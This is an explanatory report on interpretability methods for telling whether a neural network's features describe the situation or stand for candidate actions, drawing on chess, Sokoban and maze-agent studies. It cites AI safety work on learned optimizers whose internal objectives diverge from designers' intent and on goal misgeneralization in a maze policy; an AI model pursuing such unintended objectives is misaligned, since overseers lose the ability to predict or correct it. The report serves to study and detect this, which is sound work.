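# Telling Features That Describe the Situation from Features That Stand for Candidate Actions in Neural Networks

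## Networks that choose moves, and the tools for reading them

A neural network that plays a game takes a position as input and produces a score for each possible move. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until good moves get high scores. Because no programmer writes the scoring rules, finding out what the trained weights compute requires examining the inside of the network, which is the work of a field called mechanistic interpretability. One question in the field is whether a network compares possible actions before choosing one or goes straight from a description of the situation to a response.

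Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a chess network that is present whenever the network is about to move its king. This observation fits two readings equally well. The pattern might mean "an enemy piece is attacking the king". The rules require a player to answer such an attack immediately, and players often do so by moving the king, so a pattern that only describes the danger would appear before many king moves. Or the pattern might stand for the king move itself, as an option that the network is evaluating and may still reject.

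Under the first reading, the pattern is a *predictive state feature*. It describes the situation, and it occurs with the chosen action because the situation makes that action likely. Under the second, it is a *candidate-action feature*, which stands for an action the network may or may not take and helps determine whether the network takes it. The pattern could also be a *chosen-action feature*, which only records a move already selected, with no alternatives under consideration.

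Similar cases occur in real networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists a feature that is active on the eight squares around the king, but its description doesn't make clear whether these are squares the king might move to or squares it covers. Even "squares the king might move to" is ambiguous, because the feature could represent where the king can go, which is a fact about the position, or a move the network is considering.

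### From a position to a score for each move

Much of the relevant work on chess concerns Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess engine built around a transformer, the neural network architecture behind most language models. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model would treat a token (a word or piece of a word). The version studied in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. At every layer, the network computes 768 intermediate numbers, called *activations*, for each square.

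A layer of a transformer updates the activations in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for the king's square can come to depend on a rook at the far end of the file. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers for each token separately. In a standard transformer each step adds its result to what was there before:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

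where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the activations between the two steps. Leela also rescales the numbers after each addition, but the picture of a running total, to which every layer contributes, still helps. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

After the last layer a component called the policy head reads the activations of all 64 squares and gives each move a raw score, its *logit*. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

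$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

If a position allows only a king move with logit 2, a capture with logit 1 and a pawn move with logit 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the king move's logit to 3 lowers the capture's probability to 11%, even though the capture's own logit hasn't changed. Moves always trade off at the output because probabilities must sum to one, so this trade-off isn't evidence that they compete anywhere inside the network. The fact that a rejected move has a score also means little, because the policy head scores every legal move, however bad.

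When people play against Leela, it usually searches using a program outside the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this program, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines of play. It uses the policy head's probabilities to decide which moves to try, and a second output, the value head, to predict who will win from each position it reaches. The engine plays the move that the program visited most often, and training then pushes the policy head's probabilities toward those visit counts. The network therefore learns to reproduce the results of a search, but it doesn't necessarily search itself, since it may have learned rules that give much the same answers without comparing anything. The dispute is about what happens in a single pass from the position to the logits, with the outer program switched off.

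Other networks fit the same scheme with different actions. A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, scores the four directions the player can step. A language model's action is to write a token, and it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

### What counts as a feature

The simplest thing to look for inside a network is a single unit, or neuron, that responds to one recognisable thing. Some neurons do this, but many others respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to *directions*, which are fixed combinations of many units. If $\phi$ is a list of weights that defines a direction, the sum $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activations $h$. On this view the activations are roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its current strength, though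 there are known exceptions. In a convolutional network, which applies the same computation at every location of a grid, a feature may also be a *channel*, which is one of the numbers the network computes for each square, taken across the whole board.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. A weaker definition is more useful here, because whether and how the network uses a feature is in dispute. In this report, a feature is a direction, unit or channel that varies with something identifiable, so the king pattern counts as one even before anyone knows what it does.

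People name a feature by comparing the inputs on which it is active with a list of properties they find meaningful. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses a list that includes whether the player to move is in check, may still castle, or could capture the opponent's queen. The last property mentions a move, but the rules and the position determine it completely, and it holds even when the player overlooks the capture. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes one class of features that are active on the starting square of a predicted move and another for the square where the move ends. These features are tied to what the network will do, but we cannot tell from the labels whether they helped to choose the move or only registered it.

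### Tools for reading and for intervening

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. In the king example, they would run the network on thousands of positions, save the activations at one layer, label each position as check or no check, and fit the probe's weights to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

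A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without a list. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are numbers in the activations, and rewrites each set of activations $h$ as a combination of a few of them. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ holds the strengths of the dictionary's features and $D(z)$ is the reconstruction. The first term punishes inaccuracy and the second pushes most strengths to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. People or automated systems then look at the inputs on which each feature is most active and give it a name.

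The *logit lens* applies the network's own output stage directly to the activations of a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. In a language model, this gives a ranking of next tokens at each depth. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the method to Leela by passing all 64 squares' activations through the policy head, which gives a full set of move probabilities at each layer. Barez and colleagues caption their illustration of the lens as showing which tokens the model is "considering". The quotation marks are needed because the lens finds moves or words that the output stage can extract from the activations, but does not test whether later layers use them as options. A middle layer may also hold information in a form that the output stage decodes incorrectly. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a translation for each layer to reduce this problem.

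Unlike these methods, *activation patching* changes activations in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If activations copied from the first run into the second shift the answer toward "Paris", they carried the information that separates the two cases. The chess version would copy activations from a position where the king is under attack into a nearly identical position where it is safe. If the probability of a king move then rises, the copied activations evidently contain something that promotes king moves,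 but it could represent either the attack or the move.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the network's choice changes, the component mattered to that choice. The network may still have been using the component even if its choice stays the same, because networks often carry the same information along more than one route.

### Why the difference decides whether a network searches

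Interest in this distinction comes largely from an argument about AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Similarly, a network can play strong chess without comparing moves during play, because training selected good rules for responding to positions.

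A network that searches has its own objective, and training does not guarantee that it matches the one the designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and both would produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. They also worry that search could arise in systems whose builders never intended it. Both concerns are reasons to want a reliable way to tell whether a network searches, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

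Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a *plan*, which is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, from a *search algorithm*, which considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network that searches must therefore represent plans in some form. But a network that represents a plan may not be searching, because it can build a single plan from rules of thumb and act on it without comparing it with any alternative. Evidence for search would be closer to several candidate plans inside the network, together with evaluations of how good they are, which is the hypothesis that Garriga-Alonso (2023) set out to test with probes in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*.

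On either definition, then, a finding of search depends on finding represented options, and a state feature that predicts moves can be mistaken for one. Suppose a network adds a fixed amount to the logits of king moves whenever the king is under attack, and has similar rules for an undefended queen and for a pawn one step from promotion. It detects facts about the position and adds up numbers, and it represents no move before the logits. Probes would still find one feature that predicts king moves, another that predicts captures and a third that predicts promotions, and in many positions more than one would be active. Ablating the first would make king moves less likely, so it would also pass as causally important. A researcher who took these features for candidate moves would wrongly report that the network holds several options at once and chooses among them.

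*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) warns of this kind of mistake, in which a test for explicit candidates succeeds because it has picked up a correlation with a quite different cause. It also describes how a test could miss search that is present. Chess players often think about threats first, since any good plan has to deal with them, and a network might likewise search over threats or other constraints before it represents any complete move. Such a network could fail every test for candidate moves and still be searching, so a negative result is limited evidence against search. The king-attack feature still isn't evidence for search, because a network that merely detects the attack would have the same feature.

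## Features that predict an action by describing the situation

A predictive state feature varies with a fact about the input that a person could state without mentioning what the network will do, such as "an enemy piece attacks the king". Any competent network should contain many such features, since playing well requires responding to the situation. In games and mazes, these facts often concern threats, whether particular moves are available, and where a goal is or how far away it is.

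To see how well a threat can predict a move, imagine that researchers run a chess network on 1,000 positions and find a feature that is active exactly when an enemy piece attacks the king. They count how often the network then moves the king:

| | King moves | Another piece moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| King under attack | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| King not under attack | 70 | 630 | 700 |

Guessing "king moves" whenever the feature is active, and "no king move" otherwise, is right in 240 + 630 = 870 positions, or 87%. Always guessing "no king move" is right in 69%. The feature is a good predictor, but a person who had never seen the network could do equally well by checking whether the king is under attack. The feature contains nothing about where the king could go, what else the player could do or how good any of these moves would be. In 60 positions the feature is active and the network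 blocks the attack or captures the attacker instead. The network may have considered a king move and rejected it in these positions, but the counts fit equally well with a network that represents no king move before the logits.

Availability predicts moves for a simpler reason. A network that obeys the rules never makes an illegal move. Suppose castling is legal in 200 of the 1,000 positions and the network castles in 50 of them. The network then castles in 5% of all positions, but in 25% of those where the legal-move feature for castling is active and in none where it is inactive. If only one move is legal, the legal-move feature for it predicts the network's move perfectly, because the network has no alternative.

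Descriptions of the situation can also predict which goal a network will pursue. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes containing cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. A simple statistical model predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The model used only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line distance and number of steps to the cheese from the square where the two routes split. The researchers could measure all three from the maze alone, without examining the network's internals. An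 internal feature that encoded one of these distances would also help to predict the mouse's choice, whether or not the network used that feature to choose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, likewise use the training history of maze agents to predict which objects they will pursue, without examining any activations.

### Why correlation cannot settle what a feature stands for

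A trained network is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same activations and logits. Some systems then sample an action from the output probabilities, but this happens after the network has finished. For an input $x$, let $f(x)$ be the strength of a feature and $a(x)$ the action with the highest logit. The two can be correlated across inputs simply because both depend on the same facts about the input.

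A feature can stand for different things in two networks that play identical moves. In the first, it marks an attack on the king. In the second, it marks a king move as an option under evaluation, and the network evaluates that option exactly when the king is under attack. Both networks produce the table above, the same correlation between feature and move, and the same accuracy when someone predicts the move from the feature, because these statistics depend only on the pairs $(f(x), a(x))$. Collecting more positions of the same kind therefore won't distinguish the two networks.

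Mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, has the same limit. It is the amount by which knowing the feature $F$ reduces uncertainty about the action $A$:

$$I(F;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid F),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty measured in bits. In the king example, uncertainty about whether the king will move falls from 0.89 bits to 0.54, so the mutual information is 0.35 bits. But the complete input $X$ determines the action, which means that $H(A \mid X) = 0$ and

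$$I(X;A) = H(A) \geq I(F;A).$$

The raw board position therefore gets the highest possible score, even though it does not stand for a move under consideration. A low score does not rule out a candidate-action feature either. If a network evaluated a queen sacrifice in a hundred positions and played it in only two, the feature for the sacrifice would predict the move poorly.

Finding information about a move many layers before the output is also weak evidence that the network is already representing it as a candidate. The position is available from the start, and facts about it that predict the move can become readable in the first few layers. Distinguishing a feature that describes the position from one that stands for a candidate move requires inputs on which the two would behave differently, or interventions that would have different effects.

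### What the usual probe controls rule out

High probe accuracy can mislead, so researchers use several standard checks. The simplest is to train the same probe on the raw input, which for chess would be a list of which piece stands on which square. If that probe does equally well, the accuracy of the original probe on the activations is no evidence that the network computed anything. A probe for an attack on the king would probably pass this check, because whether a rook attacks the king depends on what stands between them, and a linear probe cannot easily read that from a list of pieces. If the probe succeeded only on the activations, that would indicate that the network had computed something, which could be the attack or a possible reply to it.

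Another check is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. The probe may find the property even there, because random layers mix the input in many ways. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training made the property easier to read. But training could do this for attacks as well as for candidate moves, since both could help the network play well.

The probe, rather than the network, may also have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To test for this, they use a *control task*, which keeps the inputs and possible labels but assigns the labels at random. For a probe that reads parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag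 that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

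Selectivity is open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other experiments in the paper indicated that the probe was highly selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels, so any success on the control task must come from the probe. Even without this problem, high selectivity would not show whether a feature describes the situation or stands for a candidate action. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property. For a probe trained to predict king moves, that would mean the activations encode something correlated with king moves, which would be true in both cases.

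*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) partly controls for the situation by accounting for an activation's position in the reasoning. Its probes read activations from a language model's written reasoning and predict whether patching in a given activation will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point in the reasoning, which keeps the success rate at each point but breaks the link between labels and individual activations. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion.

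In the king example, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels "king moves" and "another piece moves" among the 300 positions where the king is under attack. A probe that outperforms this control must use information beyond the attack, but that information could easily be another fact about the position, such as whether the king has a safe square or whether a pawn can capture the attacker. The researchers could hold those and other facts fixed too. If they held every fact fixed, each group would contain a single position. The network always makes the same move in a given position, so the probe would have nothing to predict.

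### Action predictiveness in robot models

Recent work on robots uses a measure with the same limit. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compared seven networks that control robot arms. Some map camera images and an instruction directly to movements. Others, called world-action models, also learn to predict how the scene will change. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations and gave each feature $j$ an *action predictiveness* score:

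$$\mathrm{AP}_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert A_t - \hat{A}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert A_t - \bar{A} \rVert^2}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_j(x_t).$$

Here $A_t$ is the stretch of actions beginning at time $t$, $\bar{A}$ is the average stretch, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the best linear prediction of $A_t$ from that one feature's strength. A score of 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

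The king-attack feature would score well on this measure. If a king move counts as 1 and any other move as 0, the best prediction is 0.8 when the king is under attack and 0.1 when it is not, which gives a score of about 0.48. A robot feature for "the cup is to the left of the gripper" would also score highly if the arm usually moved left to reach the cup.

Mai and colleagues write that a high score indicates information about future control, "not merely about the current visual state". The cup feature is a counterexample, because it predicts control by describing only the current visual state. Elsewhere they are more careful, noting that a high score does not necessarily indicate prediction of the future. They combine the score with six other measures to classify features as memorised, reactive or predictive. LingBot-VA is a world-action model that predicts future scenes before choosing movements.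 In the part that represents those scenes, the classifier labelled 53.2% of the active features as predictive. The share never exceeded 1.2% in the networks that map images directly to movements. Mai and colleagues describe the evidence as associative rather than causal. The classification also covers only whether a feature relates to the present or the future, and does not show whether the network compares alternatives.

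### Redirecting a maze-solving network

If editing a feature changes the network's action, the feature is more than a correlate of that action, but it may still describe the situation rather than stand for a candidate action. The maze-solving network is a good test of whether such edits can distinguish the two, because researchers have changed its behaviour by editing very few numbers.

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it computes 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values near the cheese, wherever they put it. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the most probable action at the square where the routes part in 40%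 of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%.

They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading there. On 13-by-13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

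The channels are most naturally described as marking where the cheese is, and the edits change where the mouse goes by giving the rest of the network a false location. The network's actions are single steps, and cheese in the same place may require a step up in one maze and a step right in another, depending on the walls. If the 11 channels held the next step, copying them from a maze with the same cheese location but different walls should often have changed the action, but it rarely did. Such copying still had some effect. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, it changed the action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 1.26% when the location of the cheese was random.

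Another of the team's experiments makes it less likely that the channels represent the larger action of going to the cheese as an option alongside going to the corner. The team subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the mouse was in the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. This fits a vector that represents the presence of cheese, since the network already had that information. A vector that represents the appeal of going to the cheese should have had more effect when added, unless the appeal was already at its maximum.

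Later work on maze agents has found features that correspond more closely to actions. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a new agent with a modified architecture that is easier to analyse. From the first convolutional layer onward, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a particular square held cheese, which is unsurprising because the cheese is visible in the input image. When the researchers kept only one direction for each action in the final layer, the agent still solved nearly all its mazes. Somewhere between its input and its output, an agent like this must convert facts about the maze into scores for steps.

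*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, near that point in the original network. In mazes like those used in training, high total activity in this channel meant the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. A researcher who tested only such mazes could have labelled the channel "the cheese is up". With the cheese outside its usual region, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the channel was highly active, but usually didn't find the cheese. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. The channel evidently promotes going up, and "the cheese is up" was the wrong label. The channel could still describe the situation, because the route to the top-right corner often leads up, or it could record a step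 the network has already selected. The post's hypothesis is that many such channels promote different steps and the last layers add up their effects, but its experiments don't test whether the network compares these effects.

The same difficulty arises when an agent has several goals. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, studies a network that must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. A probe on the third convolutional layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. Because the order is fixed, the current target is always the first item in that order still in the maze, so the probe may be detecting which items remain rather than the agent's intention.

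In a test maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same constant to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go to the green key first in up to 94% of trials. According to the author, activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the added constant makes them resemble those from a later stage of the game. If so, the agent goes to the green key because its activations misrepresent the situation, as if the blue key were already gone. The author cautions that the edit may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to select a target.

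## What makes a feature stand for an action under consideration

Editing a feature can change what a network does even if the feature only describes the situation, so a definition of a candidate-action feature has to require more than an effect on behaviour. It has four conditions:

1. *Reference.* The feature refers to a particular action, such as moving the king into the corner.
2. *Independence.* The feature can be active whether or not the network takes that action.
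3. *Evaluation.* Something in the later layers combines the feature with information about the situation to work out how good the action would be.
4. *Influence.* The result of this evaluation affects whether the network takes the action.

The action may be a single step, a step several turns ahead, or a short sequence, as long as the network can either take it or not.

Suppose a rook attacks the king, which could escape into the corner. In a network that considers this move, a feature for it becomes active in a middle layer with strength $c$. A later layer combines the feature with facts about the corner and adds $c \cdot q$ to the move's logit, where $q$ is 2 if the king would be safe there and −3 if the opponent could then give checkmate. With $c = 1$, the feature raises the logit by 2 in the safe position and lowers it by 3 in the dangerous one. The network may therefore play the move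 only in the safe position, even though the feature is equally active in both.

### Cases that fail one condition

A network could start from a desirable outcome, such as having a rook behind the enemy's pawns, instead of from a move. One feature might stand for this outcome, a later layer might compute how much it would help, and the network might add the result to the logit of every move that leads to it. The feature could also be active when the network ends up doing something else. But it fails *reference*, because it stands for an arrangement of the board that many moves could produce. The network may still be searching, since a search can run over outcomes and work backwards to a move.

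A feature could fail only *independence* in a network that picks one move by rule and then checks it. The check would lower the move's logit if the move lost the queen, but the rule never picks such a move. The feature for the move refers to an action, and the check evaluates that action. The check also has an influence, because a researcher could change the network's choice by forcing the check's result to "loses the queen". Yet the feature is never active for a move that the network rejects, so it is a chosen-action feature.

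*Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the essay by NicholasKees and janus, uses a related distinction between *selection*, which explores several paths and gets feedback on them, and *control*, which follows only one. If the check sometimes rejected the rule's proposal, the feature would meet all four conditions, although a network that could only accept or reject one proposal would be doing very little searching.

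A feature can also favour an action without anything assessing that action, and then it fails *evaluation*. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit for the corner move whenever it is active, while other features add fixed amounts to other moves. The feature refers to the corner move in the sense that it promotes only that move, and it is often active when another move has a higher total. It also influences the choice, but it adds 2 even if the move leads to checkmate. A contribution can vary between positions and still not be an evaluation. For instance, another unit might block the feature whenever the move is illegal, without anything working out where a legal move would lead.

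A network could fail *influence* if it has two outputs, like Leela, whose value head predicts who will win and whose policy head scores moves. Such a network might represent several possible moves, evaluate each one, and send the results only to the value head, since a player with one excellent move is more likely to win. If the policy head scores moves by separate rules, the network doesn't use those evaluations to choose a move. It would then lack the causal chain that a note in *Searching for Search (old)* calls for, which runs from the activations that represent a considered state to those that correspond to the action taken.

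### Features that resemble candidates

Several other kinds of feature refer to actions. They differ in when they are active and in what the later layers do with them:

| Feature | Active when the network does not take the action? | What later layers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate-action feature | Yes, when the network rejects the action | Evaluate the action and use the result to choose |
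| Legal-move feature | Yes, for every legal move not played | Possibly no more than rule out illegal moves |
| Chosen-action feature | No | Pass the selected action to the output |
| Forecast of the network's own behaviour | Only when the forecast is wrong | Predict something else, such as who will win |
| Feature that only writes to one logit | Yes, when another logit is higher | Add a fixed amount to that logit |
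| Stored value for an action | Yes | Compare it with the values of other actions |

A legal-move feature easily meets *reference* and *independence*. If a position has 30 legal moves, 29 of the active legal-move features belong to moves that the network doesn't play. The network might use these features only to lower the logits of illegal moves, and then choose among the rest without evaluating each one. But another network could start from the legal moves and evaluate each of them. Its legal-move features would then also be candidate-action features, even if they were active in the same positions as the first network's, because its later layers use them differently.

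A forecast represents an action the network is going to take. The value head might need a forecast because the likely winner depends on the next move. Altering a pure forecast might change the predicted winner but wouldn't change the move, whereas altering a chosen-action feature should change the move. One feature could also be both, with the policy head using it to produce the move and the value head using it to predict what follows.

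Stored values come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Many such systems estimate

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{total future reward} \mid s, a],$$

the reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A chess network might hold a value of 0.7 for the corner move and 0.4 for blocking the attack. Each number concerns a particular action and is present whether or not the network takes it. But the number is a verdict, and the network could have computed it from the position by rules of thumb, without first representing the move as something to assess. In this respect it is no better evidence than a logit, which every legal move has. Where the network does evaluate a candidate, the candidate-action feature is the input to the evaluation and the stored value is its result.

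### Description and direction

Philosophers have asked more generally what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters because misrepresentation can help explain a network's failures. For example, if a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, one explanation is that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb.

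A feature can carry information about an action without standing for it as an action under consideration. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which researchers speak of representations: states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that the system uses. If carrying information is enough, a brain cell that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture all at once. The king-attack feature would likewise represent both the attack and the king move that usually follows. Baker and colleagues do not treat the later levels as more correct, because each suits different research. But a claim that a network searches is about what the network does with its features, so it needs evidence that the network uses them.

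Harding's criteria fit the king-attack feature well. It correlates with attacks, later layers use it to respond to them, and it is wrong if it is active when nothing attacks the king. The criteria fit a candidate-action feature less well. If the feature for the corner move is active and the network plays something else, that isn't an error, because considering options involves rejecting some of them. Other errors can still occur. The evaluation may wrongly treat the corner as safe, or the feature may be active for an illegal move.

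The fit is poor because most such accounts concern states that describe the world. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explicitly limits an account of this kind to states that are supposed to fit the world, and sets aside states that the world is supposed to fit. One of its arguments still applies to candidate actions. A person who consistently reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost but still has a map, so a representation need not lead to success. Similarly, a network that evaluates moves badly is still evaluating them, so weak play is not evidence that it lacks candidate-action features.

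Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the two directions of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. When a grocery list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, and in the list if it is an inventory. Millikan calls representations that work like the shopping list *directive* and those that work like the inventory *descriptive*. A forecast of the network's own move is descriptive, and a chosen-action feature is directive. A candidate is more like an item that the shopper has tentatively added to the list.

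Some representations both describe a situation and direct action. When a hen finds food, its call signals the food and brings the chicks to it. The chicks probably don't reason from a belief about the food and a desire to eat, because the call leads directly to action. Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*. A feature that is active when the king is under attack and adds a fixed amount to the logits of king moves would be much like the hen's call. The question of whether it represents the attack or the response may have no answer. Either way, it is not a candidate-action feature, because nothing evaluates the response.

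Legal-move features may also have this double nature. In discussing how we perceive opportunities, such as paths to walk on and things to grasp, Millikan argues that representing a possible action is directive, because there would be no reason to represent what can be done if this never led to doing it. On this view, a legal-move feature describes what the rules allow and also has the function of sometimes leading to the move. It therefore need not be purely descriptive, but that doesn't make it stand for a candidate action. A network that filters out illegal moves and then follows habit has features that lead to action in Millikan's sense, but it doesn't evaluate any moves.

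Having both descriptive and directive content may also be too common to distinguish one kind of feature from another. Theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents by its function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if these theories treat simple representations as both descriptive and directive, they must treat all representations that way.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter standard for directive representations. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a *trigger*, because it can cause the contraction in just one way. But a state in the premotor cortex, a brain region involved in preparing movements, can represent grasping if it produces a grasp through different movements, depending on the object and the hand's starting position.

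By this standard, a feature that only writes to one logit looks like a trigger, even if it reaches that logit through several later components. A nerve cell also reaches its muscle at several junctions. Ward suggests that two behaviours might count as different only if the system that receives them responds to them differently. If the output stage responds only to the routes' total contribution, those routes don't count as different behaviours.

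Ward's standard doesn't pick out candidate-action features, though. It could include a goal that the network can pursue through different moves, such as winning the queen, even if nothing evaluates that goal. It might also exclude a candidate for a single move, since the network can make that move in only one way. None of these general accounts of representation requires *evaluation*, so the four conditions must include it as a separate requirement.

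### When no single feature plays the whole role

Transformers may not contain anything as tidy as the corner-move feature with its evaluation. NicholasKees and janus point out that information in a transformer only passes upward through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps a search can take. The layers also don't share weights, so a network that evaluates moves in three layers must learn the evaluation three times. The two writers leave open the possibility that transformers use "a giant bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb, and do nothing that people would call search.

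This leads to an objection to the definition itself. A network with a fixed number of steps can only approximate open-ended search with rules of thumb, so the difference between searching and reacting becomes a matter of degree. Such an approximation doesn't need to represent and score moves one at a time. Suppose early layers detect an attack on the queen. Middle layers then lower the logits of all moves that leave the queen where it is, other features mark the squares where it would be safe, and later layers favour moves that also threaten something. The result may be the same as if the network had listed its moves and eliminated the bad ones, but no feature stands for a particular move that the network then evaluates. A researcher who required one feature to meet all four conditions would find no candidates and might wrongly conclude that the network was doing nothing like search.

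One reply is that researchers can test the role piece by piece. They can look for features that are active for rejected moves, for components whose output depends on where a move leads, and for a causal path that connects them to the choice. Each piece may involve many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and compares the two. Each variable gets its meaning from its place in the algorithm. If the second pair is two smiling faces and a researcher sets its variable to "different", the algorithm treats the faces as different and gives the wrong answer. In a network trained on the task, no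 set of neurons corresponded to these variables, but researchers found the variables when they described a layer's activations by directions that each combine many neurons. A candidate move could be represented in the same way.

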